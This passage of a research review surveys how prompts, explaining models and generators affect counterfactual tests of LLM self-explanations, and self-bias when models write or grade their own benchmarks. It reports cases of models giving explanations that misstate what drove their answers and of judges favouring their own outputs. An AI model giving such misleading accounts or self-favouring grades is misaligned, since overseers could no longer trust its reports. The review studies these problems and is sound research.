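| Dataset | Valid, basic prompt | Valid, minimal prompt | Excess distance, basic prompt | Excess distance, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
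| Income | 97.1% | 36.3% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 19.6% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 27.1% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Under the basic prompt, models often made extreme edits. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Under the minimal prompt, models usually made edits too small to reach the target outcome. They found a smallest valid edit in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9% under the basic prompt.

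The added request also changed how models compared. On income, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both produced valid edits almost every time under the basic prompt. Under the minimal prompt, Claude's rate fell to 67% and Llama's to 15%.

A definition from the wider literature helps to explain the trade-off. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, describe the ideal counterfactual as the solution to an optimization problem:

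**minimize** distance(original, edited) **subject to** prediction(edited) = desired answer

A search program can try edits until the prediction changes. A model that writes a single reply can't test its edits this way, so it must estimate where its prediction would change. A large edit can still work if that estimate is somewhat wrong, but when the prompt asks for a small edit, even a modest error makes the edit invalid. A model that could estimate this point exactly could write edits that are both small and valid.

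Mayne and colleagues found that reasoning models could compare distances with 98 to 100% accuracy, so poor arithmetic can't explain their failures. Random variation in the predictions wasn't the main cause either, because 91.4% of Llama's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of its prediction task. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own response to the edited data. A longer prompt that told it to do so raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

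Models sometimes fail to produce valid edits even when the prompt doesn't ask for small ones. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and found that their counterfactual explanations did not always change the prediction. The near-perfect rates of valid edits under the basic prompt may be partly due to the simple datasets, where an extreme value easily reverses an answer.

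If researchers used such edits as test questions, both prompts would make the answers easy to predict without an explanation. On the income data, always predicting a reversal would be right 97% of the time under the basic prompt, and always predicting no change would be right 64% of the time under the minimal prompt. Explanations could therefore improve on these accuracies by at most 3 percentage points under the basic prompt and 36 under the minimal prompt.

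### What worked examples teach the generator

Many generation prompts include worked examples that show the generator what a good question looks like. In five of the seven examples in Chen and colleagues' StrategyQA prompt, the follow-up question swaps in another member of a category from the explanation (another building, military branch, Dutch city, omnivore or comedy), and the expected answer is the same as the original one. A generator that copied this pattern closely would mostly write questions that test whether the target model treats similar things alike.

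One of the other two examples is the question about a pea and a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues (2026) criticize this question for testing knowledge of the world more than the explanation. Using it as an example could lead the generator to write more questions with the same flaw.

Nobody has measured how strongly these seven examples shape the questions, but older research suggests that examples have less influence than one might expect. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite labelled sentences so that a different label applied, then judged the rewritten sentences by how accurate small classifiers became when trained on them.

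Replacing the worked example with an unreasonable one lowered accuracy only from 75.8% to 74.5% on sentiment and from 48.7% to 45.8% on logical inference. Removing the written guidelines had similarly small effects, and asking the model to reason step by step sometimes made results worse. Accuracy is an indirect measure of how the prompt changes the edits, since two sets of sentences can be about equally useful for training and still contain different kinds of edit.

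The same study found that GPT-3.5 had a preference that persisted when the example in the prompt changed. The task was relation extraction, in which a model names the relation between two things in a sentence, such as an object and its origin. GPT-3.5 could choose which new relation to write about. Li and colleagues averaged the results over nine prompts, each with a different target relation in its example, so that no single example would determine the choice. GPT-3.5 still heavily favoured some relations, mostly abstract ones such as "Entity-Origin". Averaging over prompts can reduce the influence of one wording, but it can't remove a preference that the generator shows with all of them.

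The generator's skill at the underlying task also limited how much its rewritten sentences helped. GPT-3.5 classified sentiment with about 93% accuracy, and its rewritten sentences improved the small classifiers by about 11 points. On a relation dataset with 42 labels, its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was only 22%, and its sentences made the classifiers about 4 points worse. In one error, it changed a flight departing from an airport into one arriving there, but listed the destination and the traveller in the wrong order in the new label.

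In counterfactual tests of explanations, the target model supplies the labels, so such mistakes can't make the labels wrong. But a generator that misunderstands the subject can still write questions that have little to do with the explanation.

### Experiments that vary only the prompt

Few experiments have changed only the prompt used to generate counterfactual questions, and they cover a narrow range of changes. No one appears to have tested how asking for a particular difficulty or persona affects these questions.

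Limpijankit and colleagues varied how many new inputs the generator wrote for each explanation. They report no noticeable effect on generality, but by their counts a smaller share of the inputs was simulatable when the generator had to write ten.

| Inputs per explanation | News: generality | News: simulatable | Medicine: generality | Medicine: simulatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 0.19 | 41 of 90 (46%) |
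| 5 | 0.51 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0.22 | 66 of 150 (44%) |
| 10 | 0.60 | 38 of 80 (48%) | 0.23 | 95 of 300 (32%) |

The drop plausibly occurs because the generator writes the most obvious inputs first and then has to move further from the explanation. Its size is uncertain, since the news results come from only 10 explanations and the medical ones from 30. Still, two studies that use the same instructions but request different numbers of questions may get different kinds of questions.

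In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, changing the request altered most of the outcomes, but rewording the same request had little effect. They had o3 write 20 versions of the basic prompt and 20 of the minimal one, then tested each on only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and one dataset, on house prices. The model's behaviour varied only slightly, and no version produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also left the overall results almost unchanged.

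Work on other generated material suggests that rewording can matter more for some models than for others. *AlienBench* (2026) scores models on how far the alien creatures they describe depart from familiar life. Its researchers wrote five paraphrases of the prompt and collected ten descriptions per model for each. Model rankings agreed more than chance would predict in most comparisons. But Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the paraphrases. Some of this variation could be noise, given only ten descriptions per wording.

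Scores can also change between samples of questions generated in the same way. *WMIP* (2026), a test of how well models track a changing state, generated four sets of questions from different random seeds. The sets' rankings of 18 models had an average correlation of 0.82, but GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy varied by 40 percentage points across sets. Researchers who compare two generation prompts therefore need several samples from each, or they may mistake sampling variation for an effect of the wording.

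A generation prompt can also affect scores by changing how the finished questions are phrased. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) reworded the instructions in its test items and ranked eleven models under each version. Among pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings being compared, between 7.4% and 24.1% swapped places. Under the most disruptive wording, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

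In the benchmarks with many models, the overall ranking is usually more stable than any one model's score. Studies of explanations often compare only two or three target models, so they benefit less from this stability.

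## How do explanations depend on the prompt and on the model that writes them?

Researchers who collect explanations also choose their format, the wording of the request and the model that writes them. Changing the format can change the gain from an explanation by 20 points, although studies disagree about which format is best. When a different model explains the same answer, its explanation still provides about nine tenths of the gain.

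These choices can change the model's answer as well as its explanation. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model writes it first, whereas a post-hoc explanation is written after the answer is already fixed.

### Reasoning first or answer first

Chen and colleagues found that chain-of-thought explanations were not substantially more precise than post-hoc ones. They had expected them to be more precise, because reasoning written before the answer seemed more likely to reveal how the model reached it.

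Hong and Roth also found neither chain-of-thought nor post-hoc explanations clearly better on StrategyQA. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the average gain across three explaining models and seven question sets was 30.2 points with chain-of-thought explanations and 31.5 with post-hoc ones. For GPT-4.1, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6. These averages include the internally inconsistent results described earlier, and with GPT-3.5-turbo more of the inconsistent rows are for post-hoc explanations. In the nine pairings of explaining model and question set where both rows are consistent, the average gains are still nearly equal, at 28.0 and 28.8 points.

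The same researchers got a very different result in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions whose answers were not in the passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's exact answer to a second question about the same passage. Hong and Roth compared six kinds of explanation, but the target model wrote only two of them, the chain of thought and the post-hoc explanation.

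The other four came from feature attribution, a method that alters parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. Three used a template to report the most influential sentence, the most influential word or both, in phrases such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". For the fourth, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same findings as one fluent sentence.

| Explanation | Length in words | Gain, GPT-5-mini as predictor | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 as predictor |
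|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 31–36 | 18.4 to 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | 36–37 | 9.9 to 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Influential sentence and word | 45–46 | 8.1 to 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 21–26 | 2.8 to 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 1.7 to 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Most influential word | 10 | −1.1 to 0.6 | −0.1 |

The ranges cover the three target models, but the DeepSeek-R1 column covers only Llama-3-8B. Length doesn't explain the differences, because the rewritten attributions were about as long as the chains of thought but produced a tenth of the gain.

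Some explanation formats may have helped by revealing what was in the passage. The published predictor prompt has fields for the two questions, the answer and the explanation, but none for the passage, although the paper's formal description includes it. If GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, a sentence quoted from it gave the predictor new facts about the text as well as evidence about the target model.

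Several results fit this reading. Quoting three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, and for Llama even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5. In the paper's example of a helpful chain of thought, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention such an office. A predictor can infer from this remark alone that the target model will call the question unanswerable. Still, quoting Llama's most influential sentence produced a gain of 16.9 points, far more than quoting a random one, so the selection mattered too.

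The benefit of quoted sentences also depended on the predictor. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, it fell to less than a quarter of its former size, while the chain of thought kept three quarters of its benefit. Hong and Roth then trained a small model to imitate each target model, adding explanations to the training data but providing none at test time. Influential sentences made almost no difference (−1.0 to 0.2 points). Chains of thought improved the imitation by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, while post-hoc explanations improved it by 4.3 for Mistral.

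The large gap between chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations in the passage study could come from the order of reasoning and answer, the amount of evidence requested or both. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to cite evidence step by step, while the post-hoc prompt asked for one to three concise sentences. The StrategyQA prompts were more alike, and neither set a length. The results therefore don't establish that reasoning first is better for questions about a passage but makes no difference on StrategyQA.

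Current reasoning models often write long working notes before they reply. Mayne and colleagues compared these notes with the explanations in the replies of the Qwen 3 models. The explanations consistently had higher normalized gain, although they averaged 135 words and the notes averaged 722. The team suggests this is because the prompt asked for the important factors only in the reply, and because predictors may struggle to find the relevant parts of a long text. Both these notes and the 30-word rationales in Hong and Roth's study are called chains of thought, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

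### The wording of the request

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt changes how useful the explanations are. They used one target model, Qwen3-32B, and three datasets covering heart disease, income and breast cancer. For heart disease, the prompt addressed the model as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. The prompts for the other datasets used similar sets of roles.

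| Role in the prompt | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2% | 80.5% | 27.4% (23.7–30.8) |
| Professional | 71.4% | 79.9% | 29.9% (26.4–33.4) |
| Specialist | 71.3% | 78.9% | 26.3% (22.8–29.7) |

The intervals overlap, so there is no sign that the role matters. But the test could have missed a difference of a few points, and it covered only mild changes to one model's prompt. The original wording had the highest accuracy with explanations but only the second-highest normalized gain, because its answers were easier to predict even without explanations. That small difference arose before the predictors saw any explanation, so it comes from the target model's answers or from chance.

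Asking a different question about the same answer can have a far larger effect. Karvonen and colleagues showed models Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, followed by the user's opinion. They selected 150 cases in which removing the opinion changed the target model's verdict and 150 in which it did not.

Qwen3-8B answered yes practically every time when asked whether its answer would change without the opinion, but it mentioned the opinion in only 1% of cases when asked openly why it had given its answer. Neither response distinguished the cases where the opinion mattered from those where it didn't. A researcher who used only one of the two questions would think the model reports being influenced almost always or almost never, depending on the question.

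A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was inconsistent in a different way. When it read Qwen3-8B's conversations and judged whether removing the opinion would change the verdict, it said yes in 67% of the cases where the verdict did change and 12% of those where it didn't. When asked why Qwen3-8B had answered as it did, Opus attributed the answer to the opinion every time. The first question names a possible cause and a specific change to judge, while a "why" question lets the model choose a cause without requiring it to judge whether the answer depended on it.

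### How much the explaining model matters

Mayne and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of models that explain their own answers, with 18 target models, 7,000 pairs of real records and five predictors. Within the Qwen 3 family, normalized gain rose at every step in size, from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest. Outside that family, larger models did not reliably score higher. Gemma 3 4B had the highest score, 36.5%, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%. Training after the initial text-prediction stage may also matter, since normalized gain rose during this later training in Olmo 3, the only family where the team could follow it.

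The subject of the questions mattered more than which of the larger models wrote the explanations. Averaged over all 18 models, normalized gain was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where its explanations made predictions worse.

In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, for example, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong answer.

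Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. For the ten models with a reported rate, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The label is somewhat too strong, because the count can include cases where all five predictors were already wrong before reading the explanation.

The team also tested the measure on questions about social stereotypes, using counterfactuals generated by a language model. Normalized gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. Either the generated questions or the subject could explain the low scores, since both changed at once. The scores were similar to those for the moral dilemmas.

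### Replacing the author of an explanation

A gain in prediction accuracy doesn't show that a model's explanation contains special information about that model. A sensible account of heart disease symptoms might help a predictor regardless of who wrote it. Explanations also reduced a general error in the predictors. When a target model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. Any reasonable defence of the original answer might have some of this effect.

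Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If the answers differed, the replacement might support the opposite conclusion. The researchers also excluded predictors from the explaining model's family. Hong and Roth ran a similar test with chains of thought on their Wikipedia questions, but they do not report matching the answers.

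| Target model | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Normalized gain, Mayne and colleagues* | | | |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |
| *Gain in points, Hong and Roth* | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 20.9 | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.9 | 92% |
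| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 21.0 | 94% |

The first five rows average the top three models in each family. Other models' figures in the last three rows average two authors, and the shares are calculated from the published results.

Self-explanations beat other models' explanations in every comparison, so it matters which model writes the explanation. In the first experiment, the lead was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. Because predictors were already right about 71% of the time without an explanation, this lead amounts to only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the benefit measured for a model's explanations comes from information that another model could have supplied.

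One case shows where the small advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time there, and Claude cited a combination of salary, position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors were right when they read the target model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

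Mayne and colleagues interpret the lead as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. Reasoning models might draw on their working notes, but the Gemma 3 models had none and still showed a small lead. In a summary of the research on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe their own reasoning to some extent, or may have learned facts about themselves during training.

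A third possibility is that the same associations shape both a model's answers and its explanations. If a model strongly associates exercise-related chest pain with heart disease, for example, its explanation could fit its other answers better than an outsider's would, even if the model had no access to how it reached any of them.

### A test in which the advantage disappeared

Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged access in a different way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. If a model could draw on private information about itself, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but the other model did just as well in both experiments.

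Both teams took the idea from earlier work by Felix Binder and colleagues, but the two experiments measure different things. In the swap test, the outside model has almost no information about the target model. It explains its own answer, which happens to match the target's, and never sees how the target responds to other questions. This test therefore measures whether a model starts with useful information about itself that other models lack. In the training test, the outside model was trained on thousands of examples of the target's behaviour, so the test measures whether any advantage remains once other models have had the chance to learn.

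Both results can be true, because a model may start with a small advantage that an outsider can make up by studying its behaviour. That would contradict a stronger claim by Mayne and colleagues, that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. Their swap test doesn't establish that claim, because the outside models had only one matching answer to work from. A more direct test would be to show an outside model many of the target's answers before asking it to write the explanation.

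The training test used about 1,400 to 1,500 test items per target model, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 2 points. It could easily miss an advantage as small as the one in the swap test, which was about 1 point of accuracy. The training test also covered only two small models, and they answered yes or no instead of writing explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure how to interpret their result. Belinda Li and colleagues had found privileged access with the same pair of models, in a narrower test where researchers planted a hint in the prompt. One suggestion is that the effect appears only under some conditions. Another is that with more varied questions, both models must first learn how the target generally behaves, and any private information would become useful only after much more training.

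### Training a model to explain itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write better explanations. Each training text was a report on earlier experiments, listing the causes of a behaviour, the edits that supported each cause and the hypotheses that had failed. The team expected the full report to work better than a short paragraph because writing it would give the model room to reason, but it brought no consistent improvement.

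The trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. If Karvonen and colleagues had used only a weak predictor, they would have concluded that the training worked. Strong predictors could already infer a lot from the conversation, so they had less to gain from an explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' study, stronger predictors also gained less, but the explanations still helped them on average (4.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 11.9 for Qwen3-32B).

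After training on yes/no questions, Qwen3-8B answered that its verdict on Reddit posts depended on the user's opinion in 82% of the cases where it did and 9% of those where it didn't. A separate copy, trained to write explanations from the same kind of experiments, cited the opinion in 84% and 82% of these cases, respectively. It had learned to mention the opinion, which it almost never did before training, but not to recognize when the opinion had mattered. The larger Qwen3.5-397B did better after explanation training, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of cases. On yes/no questions, it detected only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, with no false alarms.

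## Do models score better on tests they wrote themselves?

When a language model writes an ordinary benchmark, it also supplies the answer key, which it doesn't do when it writes counterfactual questions. Researchers may then test the same model on that benchmark. Two studies from 2025 found that models did better on their own tests than on other tests. Most studies from 2026 found little or no average advantage, but in one of these, two models each wrote a version of the test, and each ranked several places higher on its own version.

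### Measuring self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this advantage self-bias. A model's own test may simply be easier, so they compare the model with a set of reference models that take the same test:

**relative accuracy** = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

**self-bias** = relative accuracy on the model's own test − relative accuracy on a human-written test

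In an invented example, a model scores 0.80 on its own test, where the reference models average 0.60, and 0.70 on a human-written test, where the reference models average 0.58. Its relative accuracy, which is its score divided by the reference average, is 1.33 on its own test and 1.21 on the human-written one, so its self-bias is about 0.13. If its relative accuracy on its own test had also been 1.21, it would have scored about 0.72 there, so writing the test raised its score by about 8 points.

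In the experiment, seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and all seven took every test. Average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, that is about 6 and 3.5 points of accuracy.

Some of the models had probably been trained on the human-written tests. A statistical check found signs of this for two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. This contamination raises a model's relative accuracy on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is and the other models' self-bias look larger.

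The averages are more reliable than the figures for individual models. The seven models also served as the reference set, so their relative accuracies on any one test must average exactly 1. The average self-bias of 0.103 therefore means only that models' relative accuracy on their own mathematics tests averaged 1.103. Scores on the human-written test don't affect this average, so contamination of that test can't explain it.

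### Wrong labels, favoured subjects and familiar style

Yuan and colleagues suggest three reasons for self-bias. A generator may write wrong labels and then make the same mistakes when it takes the test. It may also choose subjects it is good at, or phrase the questions in a style it can interpret easily. To separate these causes, the team built tests in which the model supplied only the labels, only the subjects or only the phrasing.

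| Source of bias | Questions by | Wording by | Labels by | Effect, mathematics | Effect, language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | People | People | Model | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Subject matter | Model | o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | People | Model | People | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| All three together | Model | Model | Model | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong labels had by far the largest effect. The paper gives their contribution as 67% for mathematics and 80% for language understanding. These are shares of the sum of the three effects, which is larger than the total self-bias in both cases (0.137 for mathematics and 0.068 for language understanding). The percentages therefore don't show how much self-bias would disappear if every label were correct.

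A model tested on labels it wrote gets credit for repeating itself, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If it writes the label and later answers the question, its answer matches the label with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A second model that answers A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time matches the first model's label only 38% of the time.

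Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, models agree with their own labels at least as often as with labels drawn from the whole group. An individual model can be an exception. For example, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time agrees with itself 52% of the time, but it agrees 60% of the time with a model that always answers A.

The figure for subject matter is less reliable than the one for wrong labels. OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and relabeled the generated questions because having people do it was impractical. If o3-mini repeated some of a generator's mistakes, part of the wrong-label effect would be counted as an effect of subject matter. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also from OpenAI, may be especially likely to share o3-mini's mistakes.

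The wrong-label measurement avoids this problem because it used human-written questions with human labels. However, if a model's own questions are easier, it may mislabel more of the human-written ones. The measured effect would then be larger than the effect of wrong labels on a test the model wrote.

### A remedy that uses several generators

The paper's remedy, also called Silencer, relies on generators having different biases. It has four steps:

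1. Each generator lists ways in which questions could vary, such as their topic or number of reasoning steps. Every generator then merges all the lists and uses the result to write its questions.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer each question and give their reasoning. The model that wrote the question reads these answers and decides on the final label.
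4. An algorithm combines the tests. It starts with equal weights and averages each model's scores across the tests. It then gives more weight to tests whose scores correlate well with this average, and repeats the process until the weights settle. Generators with higher weights contribute more questions to the final test.

The table shows the effect on self-bias and on the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests. These experiments used a larger pool of 16 reference models, so the starting values differ from those above.

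| Version of the test | Mathematics: self-bias | Correlation | Language: self-bias | Correlation | Common sense: self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 | 0.110 | 0.65 |
| With steps 1–3 | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 | 0.093 | 0.66 |
| Combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Combined with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.81 |

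Including results from a second method of generating tests raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and lowered average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered it by 0.020, mixing lowered it by another 0.078, and adjusting the weights by another 0.008. Mixing dilutes the bias because each model wrote only some of the questions, but it leaves the questions themselves unchanged.

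Wrong labels seemed to be the main cause of self-bias, but correcting them helped less than that would suggest. In the mathematics tests, label accuracy as judged by o3-mini rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one label in nine was still wrong. Correcting the labels in these tests reduced self-bias to 0.111, while rewording the questions reduced it slightly more, to 0.107.

The remedy also cannot correct a mistake that all the generators make. Suppose they all give the same wrong label to 10 of 100 questions. A generator that repeats the mistake on those 10 and answers 80 of the other 90 correctly scores 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%. A better model from outside the group answers the 10 mislabelled questions and 85 of the other 90 correctly. It scores 85%, although its true accuracy is 95%.

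The generators could show no self-bias relative to one another in this example, because they all benefit equally. If one generator had labelled the 10 questions correctly, the algorithm might give its test less weight because its labels differed from the others. Shared mistakes are a realistic concern, since three of the seven generators were Qwen models or built on one, and two others came from OpenAI. A human-written test can reveal the problem only if the comparison includes models that don't make the same mistakes.

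### Writing the test and grading the answers

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a model grades the responses instead of writing an answer key. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias from writing a test separately from the bias from grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages in which models are less proficient.

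In the first condition, a model wrote 200 texts per language, and an automatic translation metric unrelated to the three models graded the translations. In the second, people had written the texts and a model graded the translations. In the third, one model did both jobs. The researchers converted the scores to ranks, where 1 is best, and calculated:

**bias** = model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks

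A negative number means that a model ranks better on its own benchmark. The figures are averages over the four languages.

| What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When one model did both jobs, it ranked itself first. For example, Gemini's average rank was 1.22 on its own benchmark, 1.51 on GPT-4.1's and 1.46 on Claude's. Part of each gap is due to GPT-4.1 and Claude also favouring themselves, which pushes Gemini down their rankings.

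Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and grading it compound. Their results clearly support the claim that grading adds to the bias from writing, since all three models showed significantly more bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less bias when they did both than when they only graded, so only Claude's results suggest that writing adds to the bias from grading. This second comparison is rough because the texts differed between the conditions.

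The researchers attribute the writing bias partly to a lack of variety. In languages the models handle less well, they relied on a few patterns of their own, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated the same word dozens of times, yet Gemini translated it into a normal English sentence.

To test this explanation, the team compared the 50 most varied texts from each model with the 50 least varied. Bias from writing the test was smaller with the varied texts, going from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to slightly above zero for Claude.

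Models also wrote texts that were easier to translate when the prompt asked for a reference translation with each text. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the translation metric improved from 8.49 to 2.73 (lower is better). Models seem to choose texts they can translate well when they have to supply the translation. The request for answers that a generator can "confidently guess" may have a similar effect in counterfactual tests.

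The bias was much weaker in languages the models know well. In a separate experiment, models wrote prompts for a chatbot and graded the responses. With English and Korean prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, while GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2 ranks. With Bemba prompts, Gemini favoured itself by 0.39 ranks and Claude by 0.18. The large effects in the translation experiment are therefore a poor guide to tests written in English.

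### Do judges favour their own outputs?

A judge may prefer its own output because that output is better. It is also likely to be unreliable on questions it answered incorrectly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter measure of self-preference, which is how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer minus how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

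A judge's score can also depend on who it thinks produced an answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, where style and quality are hard to separate. The judges' self-preference disappeared when they didn't know who had made each selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as someone else's lowered it, regardless of who had actually made it.

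Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias when models judge written text. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that switches between languages, compared scores from one judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, with human ratings. In one of its two settings, the judge overrated its own texts by 0.45 relative to texts from other model families, and those of two related GPT models by 0.52. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, but because the judge also overrated related models, excluding only its own texts would not have removed the bias. The ranking of the models still stayed the same when the researchers left out judges from the same family as the models being graded.

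Not every study finds that judges favour models from their own family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) used five LLM judges to compare two small dental-hygiene coaching models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Granite family. Neither the Qwen judge nor the Granite judge met the study's criterion for favouring its own family. Every clear difference in scores, across all five judges, favoured the Granite model.

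A judge can also score all systems leniently, which affects scores more than rankings. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied search-system tests in which either people or GPT-4 judged whether the results were relevant. On one common measure, GPT-4's judgements raised scores by about 0.07 in general, and by a further 0.03 for systems based on GPT models. On a second measure, the general increase was 0.21, and the extra increase for GPT-based systems was too small to distinguish from zero.

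### Evidence from 2026

In the most direct replication, *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the generator. The benchmark tests how well models judge conversations. A generator writes two conversations and plants a flaw in one. The judge must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

When GPT-5.5 wrote the test, it ranked second of 21 models and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus wrote the test, Opus rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the other 19 models stayed in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.979). The exact ranks are uncertain because the second version had only 107 usable pairs, down from 652 in the first. But chance is unlikely to explain both changes, since the order of the other models was so stable.

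These labels came from the instructions for planting the flaw, not from the generator's own answers, and another model checked the results. Even so, generators may differ in what they count as a "disorganized" or evasive reply, and each may more easily recognize flaws that fit its own interpretation. That would resemble the wrong-label effect, because the generator's interpretation would shape both the test and its answers.

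Self-bias was harder to find when running the code could show whether an answer was right. For *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,800 programming tasks, which people then reviewed. Nine newer models completed the code, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. Models had no significant advantage on tasks written by a model from their own family. None of the nine had written any of the tasks, so the study tested for family bias and not for a model's advantage on its own questions.

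In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) had GPT 5.3 rewrite the prose of 100 invented patients' medical records, originally written by Kimi 2.5, without changing the facts or labels. Kimi did no worse relative to the other models on the new version, and GPT 5.3 did not benefit from its own prose. On one task, finding relevant passages, all four models scored lower on the new version, and GPT 5.3's score fell the most.

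This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that style has little effect. However, Kimi also helped extract the diagnoses and findings that the researchers used to derive the labels. Both versions of the records used these labels, so the experiment couldn't detect any advantage they gave Kimi.

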